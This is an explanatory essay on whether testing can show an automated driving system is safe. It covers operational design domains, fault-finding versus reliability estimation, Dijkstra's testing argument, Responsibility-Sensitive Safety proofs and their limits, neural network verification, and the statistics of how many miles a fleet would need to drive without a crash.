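# Can testing prove an automated driving system safe, or only find its faults?

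## What is being tested, and what would count as safe?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, within set conditions, without a human driver. The best-known use is the robotaxi. Waymo opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global ADS regulation. Manufacturers must now support their safety claims with simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). How much these tests can show depends on what the system does, how testers choose the situations, and what people mean by "safe".

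### The driving task and its limits

An ADS drives by repeating a cycle many times a second. In the perception step, software uses readings from cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to work out where the road, the vehicles and the people are. The system then predicts what those road users will do in the next few seconds, plans a path and a speed, and controls the steering, brakes and motor to follow the plan. Real systems do not always separate these steps so neatly. Waymo uses both fast and slow-thinking AI for prediction alone, as Jones reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (2025). In any design, though, an error in one step affects the later ones, so the planner cannot brake for a pedestrian whom the perception software missed.

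SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Robotaxis are at Level 4. FAME's *Level 4* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, defines this level as one where the system performs the entire driving task and the fallback when something goes wrong, with no expectation that a user will step in. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over.

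A system's Level 4 classification applies only inside its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developer designed it. The manufacturer sets the boundaries. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in its original wording, the system must recognise conditions such as rain, fog, time of day, light intensity and type of road, and must bring the vehicle to a safe stop when it reaches a boundary. Any safety claim therefore applies only to a particular ODD, and good results in dry Phoenix do not support a claim that the system is safe in snow.

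Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that older safety engineering could rely on a human operator to stay within the system's limits, as a pilot avoids extreme weather. A driverless car must itself detect a cloudburst on a day that was forecast to be sunny, so its behaviour at and beyond the edge of the ODD needs testing too.

### Four places to test

In simulation, the driving software runs against traffic that a computer generates or replays. Testers can repeat one situation thousands of times with small changes, such as moving a pedestrian half a metre, and record whether the simulated car collided, how near it came and how hard it braked. These tests show how the software responds to a model of the world, but not whether real cameras on a real street would have given it the same input.

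Closed-track tests use the real vehicle, with its sensors, tyres and brakes, while dummies and hired drivers stand in for traffic. Testers set the conditions and measure quantities such as detection and stopping distance. The physics is real, but the tests still cover only situations that somebody thought of, and each run takes far longer than it would on a computer.

In tests on public roads with a safety driver, testers don't control the traffic. They record crashes, near misses and disengagements, which are moments when the driver takes over from the system. After a takeover, it is unknown whether the car would have stopped by itself or hit something. Developers can rerun these moments in simulation to estimate what would have happened. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how their employer, Waymo, combines observed collisions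 with collisions from such "counterfactual" simulations to predict a crash rate.

Driverless operation removes the takeovers, and observers see the actual crashes, injuries, traffic violations and vehicles stranded in a lane. This is the only setting in which the system does its whole job. But these observations begin only after someone has decided to take the driver out. Favarò and colleagues therefore distinguish the estimate made before deployment, which draws on simulation, track and road tests, from its later confirmation by what happens in deployment, and complain that people often confuse the two.

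### Faults, failures and crashes

A fault is a defect or shortcoming in the system that can cause a failure in some situation. A failure is an unwanted event, such as a crash, on the road or in a test. Failures range from braking late to causing a death, so a count of failures means little without information about their severity.

Suppose a robotaxi's perception software mistakes a pedestrian in dark clothes for a shadow when the sun is low. The fault is always present, but it has an effect only when such a pedestrian crosses ahead in low sun. The car then does not brake, which is a failure. Even so, there may be no crash, because the pedestrian may jump back or may already have cleared the lane. The car could drive for a year without a crash even though it had the fault from its first day.

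*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chain from hazard to harm. The probability of harm depends on how often the dangerous behaviour appears, how long the vehicle operates where that behaviour could hurt someone (exposure), and how likely it is that someone or something can still control the event. Risk combines this probability with the severity of the harm. In the dusk example, a repair would reduce how often the dangerous behaviour appears. Restricting the ODD to full daylight would reduce exposure without removing the fault.

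Some standards use "fault" more narrowly. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions such as a broken circuit. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers "functional insufficiencies", where every part works as designed but the specification has a gap or the technology is not good enough. The shadow mistake is a functional insufficiency. The broader usage is more convenient for discussing what tests can find, since either kind of defect can cause a car to hit a pedestrian.

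### Hunting for faults and estimating reliability

How much the dusk fault matters depends on how often robotaxis meet dark-clothed pedestrians in low sun. The operational profile is a probability distribution that shows how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. The ODD defines which situations the system is meant to handle, and the profile adds their frequencies. Two cities can fit the same ODD but have different profiles if one has more cyclists. Profiles also change as cities build new roads and dig up old ones, a difficulty that Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) raise in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*.

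Software engineers have long distinguished two purposes of testing, and Zhao and colleagues apply the distinction to vehicles. Debug testing looks for faults so that developers can fix them. Testers can choose any situations for it, and the best are those most likely to expose a fault. Acceptance testing estimates how reliable the system already is, so testers must sample situations according to the operational profile, meaning as they occur in actual use. Driving long distances in ordinary traffic does this more or less automatically.

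A little arithmetic shows what goes wrong when someone uses the results of a fault hunt as an estimate. Write θ for the probability that the system fails in a scenario (a short traffic situation) drawn at random from the profile. Then

θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ

where θᵢ is the probability of failure in scenarios of kind i, and pᵢ is the share of that kind in real driving. Let "failure" mean not braking for a pedestrian. Say that crossings in low sun make up one scenario in 1,000, that the system fails in one in 100 of them, and that elsewhere it fails once in a million. Then θ is 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 11 failures per million scenarios.

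A team looking for faults might reasonably run half its tests in low sun. It would see about 5,000 failures per million tests, some 450 times the true rate. A team that never tested in low sun would expect one failure per million, one-eleventh of the true rate. The first team would have done its job by finding the defect, but its failure count would not measure how the car performs in service.

Finding many faults may also improve safety less than their number would lead one to expect. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred of those might do less for road users than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. Testing to find faults and testing to estimate the failure rate do overlap. Ordinary driving also reveals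 faults, and chosen scenarios can support an estimate of the failure rate if the testers know how often each scenario occurs in real driving and weight their results accordingly.

### Four meanings of "safe"

In everyday use, "safe" often means that nothing can go wrong. In engineering terms, that would be a system free of faults, and the evidence would have to show correct behaviour in every situation the ODD allows. Nolte and colleagues point out that developers of automated vehicles cannot foresee every scenario, because public roads are practically an open world. They add that extreme caution does not solve this, since a car that hardly moves does not provide the mobility it was built for. The UN and EU rules they reviewed allow some risk to remain.

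A more modest claim is that the failure rate lies below a stated bound. To be definite, the claim must specify a severity, a unit of exposure such as miles or hours, a number, and a level of confidence, meaning how often the method behind the bound may be wrong. The evidence has to come from driving that follows the operational profile, or from tests that analysts have weighted to match it. The European Commission's 2022 regulation gave an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take 1,000 days to cover ten million hours, and supporting a bound this low with any confidence would take more driving than that.

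Many people would rather ask whether the system crashes less than human drivers do. Engineers call a favourable answer a "positive risk balance". The comparison needs a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers for the same places, roads and severities. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national fatality rate as the benchmark, and notes that the system could also be compared only with unimpaired drivers, which is a harder test.

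It is hard to compare robotaxi and human crash rates fairly because human drivers leave more than half of American crashes unreported to the police, while robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator until mid-2025. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. They also excluded motorways from the human figures, because driverless Waymo cars did not use them in the period studied. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that this figure depends partly on the coders' judgement, and it covers only one company's cars.

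Regulators and standards bodies prefer the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk", but they define it in more than one way. In the Commission's 2022 text, risk is unreasonable when the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Under ISO 26262, as Koopman and Widen describe it, a risk is unreasonable if people would not accept it in the given context by their society's moral standards. On this wider definition, a low average risk is not enough, because society may object to who gets hurt or to how the vehicle behaves.

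Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths while doubling the deaths of pedestrians. With invented figures for the same amount of driving, it might look like this:

| Deaths | Human drivers | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The system easily beats the human benchmark. Someone who counts only total harm would release it, and has a serious argument, since fifty fewer people die. But the gain goes to people in vehicles, while pedestrians, who may never have ridden in one, face twice the danger. A society that refuses to shift risk onto pedestrians would call this risk unreasonable, so the system would fail the ISO definition even though it passes the comparison of totals. It might also pass a literal reading of the Commission's "overall level of risk", although the same regulation separately forbids placing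 the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator, looks for specific defects and patterns of incidents. According to Koopman and Widen, it has not historically judged vehicles by their net effect on risk. One recall involved a driving automation system that its developer had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen argue that even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions, people would probably still see an unreasonable risk in a machine designed to break the law.

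Showing the absence of unreasonable risk therefore requires several kinds of evidence. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes two sets of criteria, one for the statistics of the whole operation and one for the risk in particular scenarios. Favarò and colleagues also want crash rates alongside tests of behaviour in single events, and hold that no one method covers everything. There is no settled way to combine such evidence. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready. Companies usually attempt this with a structured argument called a safety case, which is part of the decision on release.

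Dividing the evidence also leaves less of it for each category. To check the pedestrian row of the table, an evaluator must count pedestrian deaths separately. These are rarer than road deaths as a whole, so the same number of miles gives a less certain answer about them.

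## Why can a passed test not prove the absence of faults?

A passed test shows that a system behaved correctly once, in one situation. The standard warning against concluding more comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs", Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming*, a working paper dated August 1969, "but never to show their absence!" The same sentence appears in his longer *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970).

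Dijkstra also said this at a NATO software conference near Rome that October. The American computer scientist Alan Perlis had just argued that "a number of test cases properly studied will exhaust the testing problem". In the conference report, *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, eds., 1970), Dijkstra's reply comes next: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." The report and the second edition of the *Notes* both date from April 1970. The *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* is harsher, calling testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs.

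### The argument and its arithmetic

A tester would like to establish that the system behaves correctly in every situation its ODD allows. One failure refutes that claim. Dijkstra (1970), in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, compared this to refuting a mathematical conjecture with a single counterexample, and complained that programmers would excuse a failure as a very special case. A pass does not prove the claim, because a system can stop correctly for a million pedestrians and still hit the next one. The million passes would prove it only if they covered every case, or if there were an independent reason why the untested cases must have the same result.

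A system can have too many possible inputs to test them all. Dijkstra gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so they all have to be right.

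Driving is even harder to test exhaustively. When a pedestrian crosses in front of a robotaxi at dusk, the outcome may depend on ten parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's starting point, walking speed and direction, the brightness of the clothing, the height and bearing of the sun, the wetness of the road, the position of a parked van and the speed of the vehicle behind. With ten values for each, there are 10¹⁰ concrete scenarios, in which every parameter has an exact value. At ten seconds each, they would take about 3,200 years of nonstop driving. Ten more parameters, for rain, a second pedestrian and so on, raise the number to 10²⁰ and the time to about 32 trillion years.

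A data centre running a million simulations at once, each in real time, would get through 10¹⁰ scenarios in about 28 hours, but 10²⁰ would take it 32 million years. Testing only ten values per parameter also leaves wide gaps. If a pedestrian can start anywhere along 20 metres of kerb, the tested positions are about two metres apart.

Varying one parameter at a time would reduce the twenty-parameter problem to 200 tests. This works if the parameters do not interact, but they often do. The shadow fault described earlier occurs only with dark clothes and low sun together. A tester who tried dark clothes at noon and then a pale coat in low sun would see both tests pass and miss the fault.

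Testing perception, prediction and planning separately and then adding up the good results does not help much either. If a system has N components and each is correct with probability p, Dijkstra put the chance that all of them are correct at roughly pᴺ. With 1,000 components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that chance is only about 37%.

### When passes do prove correctness

Some input spaces are small enough to test completely. *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) checked mathematical functions such as the sine on all of the roughly four billion inputs that a 32-bit number can represent, under each of four rounding modes. A function that passes such a check is known to be correct on those inputs, despite the slogan. The same checks found that two other libraries each rounded more than 200 million sines wrongly in a 31-bit format. At a billion checks a second, one processor could now test Dijkstra's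 multiplier on every input in about seven months.

An automated driving system has too many possible inputs to test them all. A single grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and the right action also depends on earlier images.

A passed test can also show that a system handles untested cases correctly, if someone can prove that correctness in the tested case implies correctness in the others. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on Dijkstra's remark, describes the usual method, which is to divide the inputs into classes, prove this implication for each class, and test one member of each. *Toward a theory of test data selection* contains a theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Using the theorem in practice depends on showing that a test is reliable,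 which means, roughly, that any other test chosen by the same method would have given the same result.

In driving, physics is the most plausible reason of this kind. If a car braking from 40 km/h stops two metres short of a dummy, and engineers know that each extra km/h adds at most half a metre to the stopping distance, then this one pass covers every speed below 44 km/h. More generally, if the remaining gap can change by at most L for each unit of some parameter, a test that leaves a gap g covers everything within g/L of the tested value. Enough overlapping passes would cover the whole range. Brakes and tyres on a given surface behave roughly like this.

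The output of learned perception can change abruptly when its input changes only slightly. A neural network computes a score from the pixels, using millions of numbers adjusted in training, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above a threshold. Near the threshold, a slight change in the light can make the pedestrian disappear from the output. The car then does not brake at all, rather than braking half a metre late. No engineer chose which images would cause these jumps, and for a large network the limit on how much the score can change for a given change in the image is usually unknown or too large to be useful. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) also contrasts AI components with traditional engineering: their behaviour comes from the interaction of their parameters and not from explicit rules. Passed tests at noon and at midnight are therefore weak evidence about low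 sun, even though low sun might seem to lie between them.

Planning software can be just as irregular. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) examined eight open autopilots for two properties that most test methods assume. It calls an autopilot rational if passing a difficult test implies that it passes easier ones, and determinate if completing a manoeuvre from one state implies that it can also do so from every state along the way. Most of the eight did not satisfy these properties. Commercial robotaxi software may be more consistent, but a tester has to establish that before reasoning from hard cases to easy ones.

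### Knowing what the car should have done

Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of faults, but this is easy only if someone can specify the correct behaviour. A multiplication or a sine has one right answer, but for driving, testers need what they call an oracle, a procedure that looks at what happened and returns "pass" or "fail". An oracle that counts collisions is easy to build but misses many faults. It would pass a robotaxi that fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk but happens not to hit them. To catch that fault, the oracle would have to compare what the software detected with a record of who was really there.

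Li and colleagues give a similar example of false acceptance. A car approaches a green light and drives through without needing to slow down. It may have registered the light, but it might also have driven through on red. A useful test therefore has to force an observable change in behaviour.

A failed test does not always reveal a fault in the tested software either. Another vehicle may cut in so late that no car with the same brakes could stop in time. Li and colleagues find that many methods for generating critical scenarios produce such impossible situations because they ignore what the vehicle can physically do.

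Beyond collisions, people may disagree about what a car should do, such as how hard it should brake for a plastic bag when another vehicle is close behind, or whether it may cross a solid line to let an ambulance through. The recalled software that let cars roll through stop signs did what its developer had specified, so it would have passed a test against that specification.

### A proof about following distance

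Dijkstra recommended reasoning from a program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. At the Rome conference, a speaker named Lucas described a storage error in a compiler that both its writers and the product tests had missed. An attempt to prove the mechanism correct revealed the error.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to apply this kind of reasoning to driving. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated driving technology, and thought that arguing from passed scenarios to similar ones was "weak at best". Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to guarantee that a car never causes a crash. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars beside it steer into it. RSS turns five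 common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas.

The simplest formula gives the safe distance behind another car on a single lane. Let the rear car travel at speed v and the front car at speed u. In the worst case the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and during that time it may still be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. It therefore covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed v + aρ. Then it brakes at a rate of at least b and needs at most another (v + aρ)²/2b to stop. The front car stops after u²/2B. To avoid a collision, the initial gap must make up the difference:

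d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero, if this comes out negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough as long as B is larger than b. Once the two cars have the same speed, the rear car is the faster one from then on, so the gap is smallest either at the very beginning or when both have stopped.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives sample values for calculating a safe following distance: a response time ρ of 0.3 s, rear-car acceleration a of 2 m/s² during that time, rear-car braking b of 4 m/s², and front-car braking B of 8 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car covers 6.1 metres and speeds up to 20.6 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 53.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 6.1 + 53.0 − 25, or about 34 metres.

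The rest of the proof is an induction over time. Whenever the gap falls to the safe distance, the car must begin the "proper response" within ρ seconds, braking at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not start again until the gap is safe. The formula guarantees that no collision occurs during the response, and none can occur while the gap is safe. The car is always in one of these two situations, so it never runs into the one in front. This result holds for every combination of speeds and gaps, including those nobody has tested.

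### What the proof takes for granted

The formula needs the gap and both speeds, which come from perception. As *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, if the software does not detect the car ahead, there is no guarantee of avoiding it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and statistically. They want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object. If each misses something dangerous once in 30,000 hours, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss it in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This figure depends heavily on the misses being unrelated, but heavy rain could degrade cameras and lidar together.

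The car must also achieve the braking rate b. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists what can prevent this: ice, a downhill slope, a bend that uses up part of the tyres' grip, overheated brakes and worn tread. A developer could set b for the worst of these conditions, but then the car would keep the distance suited to an icy hill even on a flat, dry road, and few people would want to ride in it.

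The proof requires that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. If the front car in the example above has better tyres and brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance is 39 metres. A car that followed the rule and kept 34 metres could, in the worst case, hit it at about 23 km/h. Raising B makes such cases rarer but the driving more timid. With B set to infinity, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and needs 59 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, which means deciding what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

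Koopman and colleagues, who worked with Intel to check and improve RSS, also found that the formula itself fails if the rear car has the better brakes, because it compares only where the cars come to rest. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is behind a lorry at 20 m/s, and ignore the response time. The car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 4. Their stopping distances are 56.25 and 50 metres, so the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. But by the time their speeds are equal, after 2.5 seconds, the car has gained 12.5 metres on the lorry. If it started seven metres behind, it has already crashed, even though the formula counts that distance as safe. Hasuo's version of the theorem requires b to be smaller than B, so the theorem is still true but does not apply to this car and this lorry. Koopman and colleagues give a longer formula that does.

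All this concerns one manoeuvre on one lane. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of parts of RSS, needs separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars driving towards each other. A complete set of rules would have to cover crossings, merges, hidden pedestrians and many other situations. Someone would then have to prove that the actual driving software obeys the rules, which Hasuo considers hard because the software combines numerical optimisation with machine learning.

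He suggests a way around the second difficulty. A small decision module lets the complicated software drive as long as a safety rule holds, and switches to a simple braking controller when the car is about to break the rule. Engineers then need to verify only the module and the simple controller. This seems the most practical use of RSS, but it still depends on perception, and nothing checks the complicated software in situations that no rule covers.

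### Proofs about neural networks

Because perception is the weak point, proofs about the networks themselves would be useful. A verification tool takes a fixed network and a written specification, and tries either to prove that every input in a given set leads to an acceptable output or to find an input that does not.

One basic technique is to pass whole ranges of values through the network. Suppose a single unit computes the score 3x − 2y + 1 and reports an obstacle if the score is positive. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, the score is at least 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 + 1 = 1.6. This proves, without any tests, that the unit reports an obstacle for all of these infinitely many inputs. Over many layers, though, the calculated ranges tend to become too wide to prove anything. Tools then divide the input ranges into smaller and smaller pieces, and there can be too many pieces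 to check.

An annual competition shows progress in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round in Lisbon, which again compared tools by scalability and speed. The tools check individual networks against formal specifications, a much narrower task than verifying a whole ADS on a street.

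Faster tools would not remove the main obstacle for driving, which is that nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Proving that a network detects every pedestrian would require one, because, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* puts it, "You prove conformance to specification". An engineer can specify that a network must still detect the pedestrian in a particular photograph when the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 1%. That covers an enormous number of images, but not images of another pedestrian in a different coat. Sifakis concludes that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, the level he expects of safety-critical systems.

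### Deduction and statistics

A deductive proof allows no exceptions as long as its assumptions hold, but it does not show how often they hold. For example, the RSS formula assumes that cars brake no harder than B, but it does not include the share of cars on the road that can brake harder.

A tester who samples situations according to the operational profile and sees no failures can argue statistically that failures are rare, without understanding the software. This argument doesn't rule out any particular fault. The software may still mistake pedestrians for shadows, provided the situations in which it does so are rare enough. Dijkstra's remark doesn't contradict the argument, because it is about whether faults are absent, not how often they cause failures.

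Koopman and colleagues propose combining proof with measurement. They divide the ODD into narrow regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and prove safe behaviour within each one where they can. The car may still misjudge which region it is in, for example by taking ice for dry road. The probability of this error has to be measured rather than proved, and the rarer the error, the more driving the measurement takes.

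## How many miles without a crash would show that the system is safe enough?

The most direct way to measure a failure rate is to drive in ordinary traffic and count the failures. The best-known calculation of how far a fleet would have to drive comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. It began with Google's 55 test cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.014 deaths over the distance Google's cars drove, so the absence of deaths could not show whether the system was good or terrible.

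### The bound that a clean record supports

Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in one mile of driving. Assume for now that F is the same for every mile and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of completing one mile without a fatal failure is R = 1 − F, and the chance of completing n miles without one is Rⁿ.

Now take a system whose failure rate lies exactly at the limit that the tester has chosen. If n is so large that Rⁿ is only 5%, such a system would rarely produce a clean record, and a worse system would do so even more rarely. A tester who does see n clean miles can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. For any confidence level C, the condition is Rⁿ = 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

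n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When F is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the requirement at 95% confidence becomes n ≈ 3/F, which is three times the average distance between failures at a failure rate of F.

With the 2013 death rate as the limit, the required distance n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. The distance rises to 422 million miles for 99% confidence and falls to 64 million for 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components. At 50% confidence, a system exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

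Newer death rates change the required distance only slightly. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the 2025 rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 272 million miles. The newest official rate, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* of November 2026, is 1.02 for January to June, which gives 294 million miles. Death rates tend to be lower in the first half of the year, so the full-year rate is the better benchmark for a fleet that drives all year.

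The formula also gives an upper limit on the death rate for a given number of miles driven without a death. Google's 1.3 million miles without a death showed, at 95% confidence, only that the death rate was below 230 per 100 million miles, a limit about 210 times the human rate.

### When someone dies during the test

A single death ends the zero-failure test, but a tester can also plan a longer test that allows for some deaths. Write m = nF for the number of fatal failures to expect over n miles from a system exactly at the limit. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, the chance of seeing k or fewer is

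e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!)

This chance falls to the 5% the tester needs when m is 3.00 for no deaths, 4.74 for one and 7.75 for three. Dividing these values by the 2013 death rate per mile gives 275 million miles with no deaths, 435 million with one and 711 million with three.

The tester has to choose one of these tests in advance. Suppose someone plans for 275 million miles, sees one death, and continues to 435 million miles hoping to see no more. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance of passing at the second, so the total error rate is 7.6%. Each further extension would raise the error rate again.

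The zero-failure test would also often fail systems that are safer than human drivers. A system with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system is worse than human drivers.

### Measuring the rate and beating human drivers

A bound shows only that the rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock's second calculation finds how many miles it would take to estimate the rate itself to within 20%. If a test produces x deaths, the standard deviation of that count is about √x, so a 95% interval extends roughly 1.96√x on either side. As a fraction of x this is 1.96/√x, which falls to 0.2 when x reaches (1.96/0.2)², or 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the fleet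 of 100 cars.

The third calculation concerns a system that really is 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. How far must it drive before the difference stands out from chance? Call the human rate H and the system's rate λ. Over n miles the system has (H − λ)n fewer deaths on average than human drivers would, while its own count varies by about √(λn). For 95% confidence, the gap should be at least 1.645 times this variation, so

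n = λ (1.645 / (H − λ))²

This comes to about 5 billion miles. But a system that drives this far has only a 50% chance of showing its advantage, because it will have more deaths than expected about half the time. To raise that chance (the "power" of the test) to 80%, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842 and get just over 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the system about 99. A system only 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion miles for the same chance.

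Less severe failures are much more common, and the distances shrink in proportion. These are Kalra and Paddock's results for three severities:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to bound the rate at the human level | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate that rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
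| Miles to show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The human rates have hardly moved since. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 74 people injured per 100 million miles, and its count of police-reported crashes works out to 188 over the same distance. The zero-failure distance is of little practical use for crashes, because any fleet that drives in traffic will eventually be hit by another car. The last two rows are more realistic.

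An ADS's injury rate is only indirect evidence of its death rate, because an ADS may fail in different ways from human drivers. In 2024 one person died on American roads for about every 62 injured. If this ratio also held for an ADS, halving injuries would halve deaths. But an ADS might avoid most low-speed collisions and yet, very rarely, fail to brake at all for a pedestrian. If it injured half as many people as human drivers do, but killed one person for every 30 injured, it would kill slightly more people than they do.

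The 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024 work out to 0.21 per 100 million miles. To show that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 1.4 billion miles without killing a pedestrian, five times the distance needed for all traffic deaths combined.

### What 95% confidence means

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains what the RAND figures mean. If a system's true failure rate were above the limit, its chance of covering that distance without a failure would be at most 5%. The 95% is therefore the minimum chance that a system over the limit would fail the test, not the probability that a system that passes is under the limit.

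Even if a system with a death rate above the human rate has only a 5% chance of passing a test, a system that passes can have a much higher chance of being over that limit. Suppose 1,000 systems each drive 275 million miles, and those with no deaths pass. If 900 have a death rate just above the human rate and 100 have a tenth of the human rate, about 45 of the 900 will pass by luck, along with about 74 of the 100. About 38% of the 119 systems that pass will then be over the limit. If instead 900 systems had the lower rate and 100 had the higher one, fewer than 1% of those that passed would be over the limit.

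To calculate the probability that a particular system is safe, an assessor needs an estimate of that probability from before the test. Bayesian methods include such an estimate. The classical bound does not require one, so people who disagree about the system beforehand can still agree on the bound.

### The results of 1993

Researchers asked the same question about aircraft and nuclear plants long before robotaxis existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), written by Butler and Finelli at a NASA research centre, considers systems that are allowed to fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait on average over a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. To distinguish this system from one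 ten times worse, with a small chance of error either way, they would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years on average with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli then considered two possible shortcuts. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

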